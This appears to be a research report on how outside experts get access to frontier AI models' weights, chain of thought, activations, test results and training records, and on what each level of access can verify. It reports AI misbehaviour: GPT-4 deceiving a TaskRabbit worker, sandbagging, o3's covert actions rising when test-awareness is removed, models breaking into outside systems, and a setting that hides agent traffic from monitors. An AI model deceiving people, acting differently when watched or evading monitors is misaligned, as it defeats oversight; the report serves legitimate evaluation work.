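# Access by Outside Expert Advisers to Confidential Information about Frontier AI Models

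## Who outside advisers are and what developers keep confidential

Outside expert advisers are specialists who assess an AI developer's models but do not work for the developer. Governments appoint some, and developers give others access. Their assessments inform decisions about releasing, buying, restricting or regulating the most capable AI systems, and depend on information that developers mostly do not publish.

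In a typical case, a company finishes a new model, tests it for some weeks and announces that it is safe enough to release. A ministry asks a handful of experts whether to believe the announcement. The experts can use the product once it is on sale and read whatever the company has put on its website. They cannot see the full test results, the version of the model without safeguards, the training records or the memos of employees who had doubts, all of which are on the company's servers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. A reader can rarely tell from such material under what conditions a company ran a test, whether the result carries over to other uses, or whether somebody softened or left out a bad finding.

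### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, but there is no agreed cutoff. Brundage and colleagues include models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) presents competing definitions, one of which counts a model only if it could also pose severe risks to public safety. Some critics reject the term as hype that distracts from harms already occurring. Under any definition based on capability, a model stops qualifying once newer models sufficiently surpass it. GPT-4, the OpenAI model with which the history below begins, was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

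A model acquires its abilities through training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), developers often train models of this kind in two stages: the model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, and the developer then adjusts it with further data until it gives answers that human raters prefer. The second stage is a form of fine-tuning, or additional training for a particular purpose. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model.

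An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It may be a set of exam questions, or a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. Many models write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, while they work on a task, and developers often hide this text from users. Outsiders want to see it partly because a model may underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that an assessor might be able to recognise some cases of sandbagging only by reading the chain of thought.

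A system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model, describes the risks the developer looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. A risk report goes further and argues, with evidence, about how dangerous the developer's models are. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in it why the model is safe to deploy. A risk report can have two versions. Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, the unredacted version of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 for a review published in March (METR, 2026), and published a redacted version.

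### Adviser, evaluator, auditor, regulator

People outside the companies do four different jobs, which public discussion often conflates. An adviser gives a judgment to someone making a decision, and may never use the model. An evaluator runs tests and reports the results. An auditor compares what a company claims and does with a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and assessment of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non ...". A regulator is a public authority that can compel a company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing. The other three have no such power, and see only what the company shares voluntarily or must share under a law or contract.

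The distinction between evaluators and auditors affects what can be concluded from their work. If an evaluator reports that a model failed to copy itself to a new server, that is the result of one test. It doesn't show whether the company follows its own safety policy, which is a question for an auditor. There is some dispute about whether auditing is the right model for this work. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) suggested that outside examiners resemble scientists more than auditors, because the important dangers may not be on any checklist yet. Anderljung also co-wrote the 2026 paper that calls for audits. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the later proposal would also have auditors choose their own measures instead of validating the company's.

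One person can do several of these jobs. OpenAI divides its outside assessments into three kinds, and a single kind can involve more than one role. In the first, organisations evaluate early versions of a model by running their own tests. In the second, outsiders advise on tests that OpenAI has run itself. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model adversarially to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with it, and it asked outsiders to review the method and recommend changes. It adopted some of the recommendations and gave reasons for declining others. In the third, subject-matter experts both test and advise. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited them to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, and to score how much the answers would help an expert like themselves and how much they would help a novice. One of these experts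 could also sit on a government panel, and a minister who hears from her would need to know in which capacity she is speaking.

### Three positions to speak from

An expert's position determines what they can see and what they may repeat. Some hold government appointments. Britain set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million so that neutral third parties would carry out risk assessments, and the European Union has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts who advise the European Commission's AI Office. These experts' access depends on statute or on what their government has agreed with the companies.

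Other advisers are invited by a company and sign a contract with it. They range from a specialist who spends a few hours using a chat window to an embedded evaluator, who works temporarily in the developer's offices but is paid by another organisation. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as bespoke, with terms that the public rarely sees, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Anderljung and colleagues write that whoever decides on access has a de facto veto over the examination. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and makes no payment conditional on the result.

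The remaining experts work only from public material, so they don't need permission and have no duty of confidentiality. They can test a released product, or the model itself where the developer has published the weights.

An organisation can move between these positions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of them labelled "partnership". The other three, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for the work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

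It is harder to tell whether an individual has confidential access. METR's confidentiality policy, which METR (2026) published in part, tells staff to base any comment on a developer on public information only. A METR researcher who has spent a month with an unreleased model will therefore discuss its developer in public much as a well-read outsider would. The policy also lists confirming that METR does *not* have access to something as a slip, because a listener can infer by elimination what METR does have access to. Being given access can also affect what advisers publish in ways that no contract requires. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* disclosed that METR had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though it stood by its conclusions. Without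 such a disclosure, readers of an assessment could not tell whether its writers had made similar choices.

### Why developers keep evidence confidential

Developers of commercial products would be expected to cite competition as a reason for confidentiality, and OpenAI did so in 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in a university index of developers' transparency, gave GPT-4 a score of zero for disclosing the size of its training data and cited the same passage. Because OpenAI gave both reasons together, an outsider cannot tell which applies to which omission. Outside advisers would have to see the withheld details to judge whether they should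 stay confidential, and OpenAI said it planned to show further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Theft is a separate worry, since anyone who steals the weights has the model. Anderljung and colleagues note that a leak of the training methods, or even of a model's size and capabilities, can help a malicious actor build a similar one, and that wider access raises this risk. Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and ran up a substantial bill with it. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only for public models, so the damage was small, but METR also holds confidential information from developers and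 counted both episodes as near-misses.

Some findings are dangerous to publish. OpenAI had experts examine whether GPT-4 could help someone acquire nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and the system card reports their conclusions in general terms. Where it reproduces a question about making a toxic substance at home, a placeholder replaces the chemical's name. This precaution is easy to defend, but it means that readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of how useful the model's answer was, which is what a government would want to know.

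Developers also keep information confidential to protect their customers' privacy. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information to include anything the outside assessor learns about the company's customers, finances, suppliers, products and research. The definition also covers the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. Privacy probably matters most when the evidence consists of real conversations, such as records of how people have tried to misuse a model.

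Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and a company can lose that protection by sharing them with outsiders. A developer that has asked its lawyers to investigate a safety incident therefore has a reason to withhold their findings even from a reviewer it trusts. OpenAI's published excerpts do not mention privilege, though they let an assessor disclose what a law or court order requires.

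These are mostly reasons to be careful about who sees the evidence, and few of them would justify withholding it from everyone. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies routinely show sensitive files, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Companies can also use secrecy to hide harm. Anderljung and colleagues recall that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is guarding a trade secret or hiding a bad result.

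### From the GPT-4 tests to 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI conceded that its selection favoured people with higher education or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

One participant, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, is now METR, ran its own test of whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It tested whether such a system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included carrying out a phishing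 attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

OpenAI listed the gaps in ARC's access. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never saw the version released to the public, which could take in more text at once and solved problems better. Although ARC's result was reassuring, OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about the released model's risky capabilities.

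In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws attention to ARC's fuller account, in which a human suggested and facilitated many of the steps. Anyone who read only the short version in the system card would have overestimated what the model did on its own.

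METR has since said that people should not regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which it tested in the same period. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of it. ARC had neither a right nor a duty to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that they would affect the decision to release. METR also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Of the four roles, ARC's was that of an evaluator, though it did not finish its test and some of the public mistook it for an auditor.

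Governments acted quickly after that. By November 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues surveyed the field, Britain had its taskforce, fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that called for outside testing, and the European Parliament wanted independent experts involved in designing and testing the largest models. Outside testing itself expanded more slowly. Google let outside groups query a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and allowed them to switch off its safety filters, but they had only black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs and read outputs. In METR's own list, the next evaluation after March 2023 is of GPT-4o in August 2024, almost seventeen months later. Reports on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed that autumn.

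The GPT-4 tests had already raised most of the questions that came up in later arrangements. How much more can an expert learn from the weights or the training records than from a chat window? Could someone without any access have caught a false claim? Did reading unpublished evidence change reviewers' assessments? There are also legal questions about which experts a developer must admit if a European or American authority demands it, what those experts may say afterwards under their clearances and contracts, and how a company can show its evidence without losing control of it. The last question is whether an adviser who gets everything they ask for has enough to support a judgment that others can rely on.

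## Model weights, evaluation results and training details as different kinds of access

A developer that has "given access" to an outside expert may have let her query the model, read about how the company built and tested it, or both. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and the time an evaluator has to work as three separate dimensions. They argue that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator who has the whole training dataset but can only send prompts to the model will still find it very hard to detect a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. An evaluator with only a few days can make little use of a large file of documents.

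### Access to the model

The lowest level of access is an ordinary subscription to the public product, which lets an expert look for harmful answers. But the product's safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and request limits may prevent her from running enough trials for a statistically meaningful result. Her findings also come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

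With early black-box access, an outside adviser can report a dangerous ability while the company can still delay the model or add safeguards. Advisers usually work through an API, an interface that lets their software send thousands of prompts automatically. Brundage and colleagues found that only a few outside evaluators had early or privileged access at the end of 2025, and the developer chooses them. In September 2026, Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

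Prompting alone is a poor way to measure rare behaviour. If a model gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, because the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is then roughly three divided by the number of trials. Over ten million similar requests, that rate would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of prompt the tester sent.

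A refusal is weak evidence about a model's ability, so the next level of access is to a version without the training that makes it refuse, which developers call "helpful-only". Testers may also be able to switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. An expert who runs the same questions with and without these protections can estimate how much of the model's apparent safety depends on them, and can better judge what a user could obtain by getting around them.

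A helpful-only model could still be sandbagging. Its raw chain of thought may reveal this, for instance if the model works out the right answer before giving a wrong one. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cites system cards in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic report that recent models speculated in writing about being tested. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let METR test internal models with chain-of-thought access for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

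Charnock and colleagues call the next group of permissions grey-box access. One of them lets the tester see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. She can multiply these probabilities along a particular dangerous answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it, even if it has never appeared in a trial. This method covers only the wordings she checks, but it needs far fewer samples for a precise estimate than repeated trials do.

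Fine-tuning, which is also in this group, can help a tester check whether safety training removed an ability or merely made the model unlikely to display it. The tester trains the model further on a modest set of examples and sees whether the ability comes back. Some attackers could do the same, either through a fine-tuning service that the developer sells or with stolen weights. OpenAI listed the lack of fine-tuning as one of the gaps in ARC's test of GPT-4.

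Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. An expert who can read them can look for signs of something that does not appear in the model's output. For example, she might record activations while the model handles true and false statements, train a simple classifier (a probe) to tell the two apart, and then apply it to the model's answers in a test. If she can also change activations, she can add or suppress the pattern she found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is called steering, and it helps to show whether the pattern affects what the model does. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes many such methods. One erases a concept from the model's internal representation to test whether a behaviour depended on it. Another searches for backdoors using gradients, which measure how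 sensitive the output is to small changes in the input or the weights.

Sources define "white-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues count limited observation of activations as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for full access, including the ability to change them, while Apollo Research uses "white-box" for both. They agree that testing a model only through prompts misses things. Much of the evidence for this comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues note that white-box methods have been most useful on these models for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging.

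### Examining the internals without a copy of the weights

The expert can use all of these methods while the weights stay on the developer's server, which runs the model. She sends a prompt and asks for the activations at a certain layer, and the server returns either those activations or only the output of her probe. For steering, she sends the pattern to add. For fine-tuning, she sends the examples, and the server trains a separate copy that she can then query. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that an evaluator can indirectly run arbitrary processes on a model without copying its parameters (weights).

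Under this arrangement, the expert can run only the operations that the developer's interface supports, and she has to trust that the server is running the model the company says it is. With her own copy of the model, she could design new experiments freely, keep the developer from seeing her tests, and repeat them after the company had withdrawn that version. But giving her a copy would be much riskier for the developer, because whoever holds it can run the model without any of its safeguards. Each increase in access adds some risk of theft or leakage, and RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has charted these risks by type of access in a matrix.

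Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer does not release. Neither they nor Apollo Research, writing four months later, reports a case in which a developer gave an outside adviser a copy of such a model's weights. A confidential arrangement could exist, but there is no public example.

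### Information about the model

A reviewer without access to the model can still find serious faults in a developer's case if she sees the right records. How much she learns from evaluation results depends on their form. The least informative form is an assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, a case cited by Charnock and colleagues. A fuller disclosure describes the test methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. The fullest provides complete internal reports and transcripts, in which a reviewer can see whether the model failed a task because the task was too hard, because the model refused, or because the testers had not tried hard enough.

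The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three ways of checking a company's results. Each needs different material:

- Replication means running the company's tests again. It can expose coding errors and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt, but it requires a near-identical model as well as the original prompts and scoring rules.
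- A methodology review needs only documents. The reviewer might notice that a bioweapons test measures general microbiology, though she would not catch a mistake that arose while the test was running.
- In a holistic review, the expert follows the argument from the evidence to the decision to release, looking for selective use of results or for claims that rest on a lack of evidence. She has to work from documents that describe how safeguards should work, and these may differ from how they do work.

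Information about training data helps an evaluator decide where to look. If she knows that a developer excluded virology papers, she can test whether the exclusion worked. If she also knows how much hazardous material got past the filters, she can estimate what the model may have learned. Charnock and colleagues propose that the most open developers disclose the composition of the dataset, explain how they selected and filtered it, and let evaluators run controlled searches on it. They found no frontier company that appeared to have gone beyond the lowest level, which covers the topics included and excluded and the subjects of fine-tuning.

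Training details can help outside advisers find out how a problem in a model arose. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer scores what the model does and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the scoring sometimes gives high marks for a convincing lie, training may teach the model to lie. Advisers can check for this in the scoring rules and the records of scored attempts, which customers don't see. They can also compare checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, to find the stage at which a problem appeared.

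The case for disclosing architecture, the size and arrangement of a model's components, is weaker. Charnock and colleagues do not list it among the information that evaluators of dangerous capabilities need, although someone interpreting activations would need to know which part of the model they came from. Developers guard it closely. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, but press accounts disagree about whether that access includes architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists architecture among the subjects that staff may not share with the team. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, lists it among the details that Anthropic may ask METR to remove from publications. METR could see the architecture and use it in its reasoning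 only if the second account is right.

Details of a model's safeguards help testers attack them more efficiently, but would also help malicious attackers if they leaked. A tester who is told a filter's error rates, thresholds and known weaknesses can concentrate on the likely gaps. The AI Security Institute says this sort of access, including non-public tools and safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI, has helped it evaluate their models.

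Incident records show how a system has failed in practice. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR has proposed investigating incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Without studying the training conditions, an investigator could establish what a model did but would struggle to tell an isolated failure from a tendency that training had produced.

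Evaluators can easily overlook records of internal use because they concentrate on the model about to go on sale. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting error portfolio blindness. A developer may also be running research models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An assessment of the flagship model can be correct and still mislead a minister about the company. To find these other systems, an outsider needs a list of what the company is running, and preferably records of how it uses its computing hardware, since an undisclosed training run would have to appear in those records.

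### Time and working conditions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. They argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can apply the tools they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. A longer period delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version it sells differs from the one tested.

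Most methods that use deeper access take longer, because someone has to build probes or prepare fine-tuning data before the test can begin. Deeper access can also save some time. An evaluator who sees the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples, and one who has read the company's test reports doesn't have to rediscover known problems.

Other conditions can decide whether a result is usable. Evaluators need enough computing power for long runs, engineers who can answer questions, and continued access to the same version so others can repeat the work. They also need some privacy from the developer, which could otherwise learn the test questions and train on them. The EU Code says that companies should not store or analyse outsiders' test inputs and outputs without permission. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting several weeks to a few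 months and relying mainly on black-box access would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit with grey-box access, extensive documents and staff interviews might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight might cost several million dollars a year.

### What "appropriate" access could mean under the EU Code

The Code says that evaluators should have "appropriate" access but does not list what that includes in each case. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. A company can meet the "appropriate" standard through best practice (what providers generally accept as working best), the state of the art, which is ahead of best practice, or even more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

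| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, assertions about internal tests, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities, sampling settings, classifier responses | AL1 plus detailed test methods and tool configurations | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
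| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and classifiers, and custom training objectives | AL2 plus dataset contents, full test reports and transcripts, internal access rules | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where capabilities change sharply or the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. Even AL1 is more than many outsiders have had, if only because of the 20 days. They treat AL2 as the state of the art because companies have already, on separate occasions, allowed fine-tuning, shown probabilities and shared details of safeguards. They also consider it "clearly within reach", since they expect it to add little security risk and think companies could probably manage that risk with existing technical and legal safeguards.

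Charnock and colleagues admit that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could consult only public information about current practice. "Best practice" also depends on what providers accept, so if most developers gave outsiders little access, little would be needed to meet the standard. However, the Code's list of what evaluation teams should have includes activations and gradients "as appropriate", and the Code refers to the same list for outside evaluators. A regulator could therefore reasonably read the Code as requiring some AL3 access for a sufficiently worrying model.

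### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research argues that evaluators looking for deception already need the highest level of access on this scale because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could pass every black-box test and behave differently after release. Reading the chain of thought helps only as long as the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested.

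The most direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought during tests and measured how often it took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted it. The model therefore took covert actions less often in both cases when its reasoning mentioned a test, though the different starting rates make the sizes of the two effects hard to compare.

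Apollo relies on Anthropic to detect when a model is aware of being tested but does not say so. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic found unspoken signs of this awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases for its Mythos Preview model, while the model mentioned the possibility in 0.8 per cent. A related technique later found such signs 16 per cent of the time where the model had said nothing. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

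Apollo therefore recommends that outside evaluators get at least the raw chain of thought, activations, relevant tools, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. It also recommends that they be able to steer the model to reduce its awareness of being tested if the developer does so in its own safety tests. In general, it says, outside evaluators should have the same access that internal ones had, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

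The evidence supports a narrower conclusion more firmly than it supports the full list. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit the chain of thought, which is more than ordinary black-box access but does not involve activations. The case for access to activations rests mostly on developers' analysis of their own models, and the percentages depend on the accuracy of the tools that interpret the activations. Apollo also draws on an unpublished working paper led by the auditing organisation AVERI, so readers cannot check that part of the argument. The secure facilities in which outsiders might do this work still have to be built. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers and would receive the access it recommends, which is a reason to want its findings replicated, though not to dismiss them.

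More realistic tests might reduce the problem without any access to internals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a test environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. If that holds for newer models, evaluators could learn a lot about how models behave in real use without internal access. The paper still discusses evaluation awareness among its limitations, and a model that cannot reliably identify a test may still suspect one.

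Developers start from a different default. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary for the purpose of the assessment, with protection for training data and weights. An outsider who wants activations must therefore explain why she needs them, whereas under Apollo's rule the company must explain why she doesn't. The company is better able to meet that burden because it knows much more about what its internal tests revealed. Anthropic has moved some way towards Apollo's rule with METR, whose team, according to Infobae, has internal tools that Anthropic describes as on a par with those of its own risk assessors.

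### Five claims and the access needed to test them

The amount of access advisers need depends on the claim they are testing. The table below pairs five typical claims with the least access needed to test each one seriously. The pairings are inferences from Charnock and colleagues' access levels and from Brundage and colleagues' account of what auditors can detect with different evidence.

| Developer's claim | Least access to the model | Least information | What could still be wrong |
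|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot help a novice make a pathogen" | Helpful-only version with classifiers off; fine-tuning if users can fine-tune it | Test methods, scoring and transcripts, including any trials with novices | Users may draw more out of the model than testers did |
| "Our safeguards block dangerous requests" | The release version, with visible classifier responses and classifiers that testers can switch off | Error rates, known weaknesses, evidence that customers get the same configuration | Attackers may find new methods after release |
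| "The model behaves the same outside tests" | Raw chain of thought that testers can edit; activations and steering if the model may hide its awareness | The developer's own findings on evaluation awareness | Probes may misread the activations |
| "Training did not reward deception" | No level is sufficient, though checkpoints help | Scoring rules, samples of scored attempts, interviews with training staff | The problem may lie in records nobody sampled |
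| "The model does not greatly speed up our own AI research" | Not essential, though trying the internal version helps | Records of internal use, measures of research output, full survey data | Staff may misjudge the effect, or it may come later |

Even a high level of access to the model may not be enough to check the pathogen claim. An expert with full control of the model could establish that it gives accurate instructions, but she couldn't learn from the model alone whether a novice could follow them in a laboratory. For that, she would need to see results from a trial with novices, or at least a good argument that the company's written tests are an adequate substitute.

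A reviewer who has only the model cannot check the claim about training. A model might behave honestly in every test even though its training occasionally rewarded a lie, and a dishonest model might have learned to lie from its training text rather than from rewards. The reviewer has to look at the scored attempts from training, and there will be far too many to read. If one attempt in 10,000 rewarded deception, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. To reach 95 per cent, she would need a sample of about 30,000 or a reliable way of searching for suspicious cases. She would also have to know that the company had given her records from every training run, which is why Brundage and colleagues reserve confident statements about undisclosed runs for audits that include a detailed account of computing use.

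For the claim about AI research, the problem may be the evidence itself. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that little could be learned from the survey about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and earlier research on how badly people calibrate their answers to such surveys. If a company has collected no better evidence, an outside adviser would not get it through deeper access and would have to ask for new measurements.

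## Whether advice without access can check a developer's claims

Governments, insurers and corporate buyers want to know whether a developer's safety claims are true, and most of the outside advice they get is based on public material. How far they can rely on that advice depends on what information is needed to check each claim.

### What counts as checking

An adviser has checked a claim only if she would probably have found out if it were false. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for running tests. An adviser reads the announcement, finds it clear and plausible, and tells the minister so. She has not checked the claim, because the announcement and her advice could have been the same if it were false. If she spends two weeks trying to make the model escape, using methods that have worked on similar models, she has checked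 the claim for that version and those methods, whether or not the model escapes.

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. This report's definition adds a condition on the adviser's method, and the word "probably" makes whether that condition is met a matter of degree. An examination with a 30 per cent chance of exposing a false claim yields some evidence, but few people would call it a check.

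Advisers can also review a developer's written argument without seeing the underlying evidence. They check whether the conclusion would follow if the evidence were as the developer describes it, and they may find serious faults. For example, a developer might argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon because it refused a thousand requests for help. Refusals reveal little about ability, so the conclusion would not follow even if all of them were genuine. But if the logic is sound and one of the reported results is false, advisers will not discover the error by reviewing the argument alone.

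An expert without access may have good grounds for endorsing a developer's claim, such as the developer's past record or her own knowledge of what similar models can do, and she may well be right. But a minister who hears that three independent experts agree with the company should still ask whether any of them would have noticed if the company were wrong.

### The argument against relying on public material

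The case that advisers need confidential access has three steps:

1. Checking a claim requires evidence that would look different if the claim were false.
2. For many safety claims, only the developer holds that evidence.
3. Advisers without access to it therefore cannot check those claims.

The requirement for evidence that would look different if the claim were false follows almost directly from the definition, but it excludes much of what outsiders read. A careless developer can publish a long system card, sign a voluntary commitment and praise its safety team, just as a careful one can.

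*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report to governments, and the list is a fair summary of the evidence outsiders lack. It includes plans for upcoming training runs, the results of internal safety tests, near misses, and occasions when a company's own safety procedures failed or nobody followed them.

Claims about how a company uses AI internally are especially hard to test from outside. Developers now give their own models research and engineering work, and say that they monitor these agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging such a claim requires knowing what tasks and permissions the agents have, how much of their activity the monitors cover, and whether anybody reviews the alerts. It cites a flaw that METR found while working inside Anthropic,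 and that no customer could have come across, in which changing one software setting could hide an agent's traffic from most monitoring.

Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers. As systems grow more complex, their final output also reveals less about how they produced it.

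A developer can have evidence that it hasn't examined. Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and, according to Charnock and colleagues, the incidents initially went undetected. A company in that position could sincerely claim that its tests had harmed nobody, and an adviser who judged the claim by the company's honesty would have been misled.

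### What outsiders can find out

Advisers without confidential access cannot check many of a developer's safety claims, but they can test some of them using released products and published weights. If a developer says that its product refuses a certain kind of request, one successful attempt to get around the refusals shows that they are not complete, while a long, skilled search that fails is evidence that they are robust. Outsiders can generally refute a claim more easily than they can confirm it, because a refutation may take only one example.

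An adviser without access can test only the product the company serves her on the day of the test. Brundage and colleagues note that a company can change filters, tool access or the rules for routing requests between models without changing the model itself, sometimes only for certain users or at certain times of day. They call the resulting error configuration drift. A finding that was correct when she made it may no longer describe what customers are using.

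Public documents also allow some checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on what their published safety policies commit them to. For transparency about test results, Anthropic scored 77 per cent, OpenAI 64 per cent and Google DeepMind 43 per cent. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Anyone can repeat the scoring, and would easily catch a company that falsely claimed to have made this commitment. But the scores measure only promises, which a company with a high score may not keep.

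Documents can also contradict one another. A careful reader would notice if a developer promised outside testing before every release in its policy but listed none in a system card. But Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies as providing for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's as providing for it when "available and feasible". A release with no outside testing would be consistent with any of these policies.

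Current and former staff can give advisers unpublished evidence without the company's permission, such as an account of a manager dropping an alarming test result, so the developer does not fully control the evidence. But advisers cannot count on anyone coming forward, and silence from staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Charnock and colleagues suggest that employees may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they have never raised with management. If so, some of what staff know will come out only when outsiders are on site.

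The victims of a failure may also hold evidence, though only after the harm has occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a company in that position has its own records of the intrusion.

The table applies the definition of checking to eight typical claims. The verdicts are inferences from the cases above.

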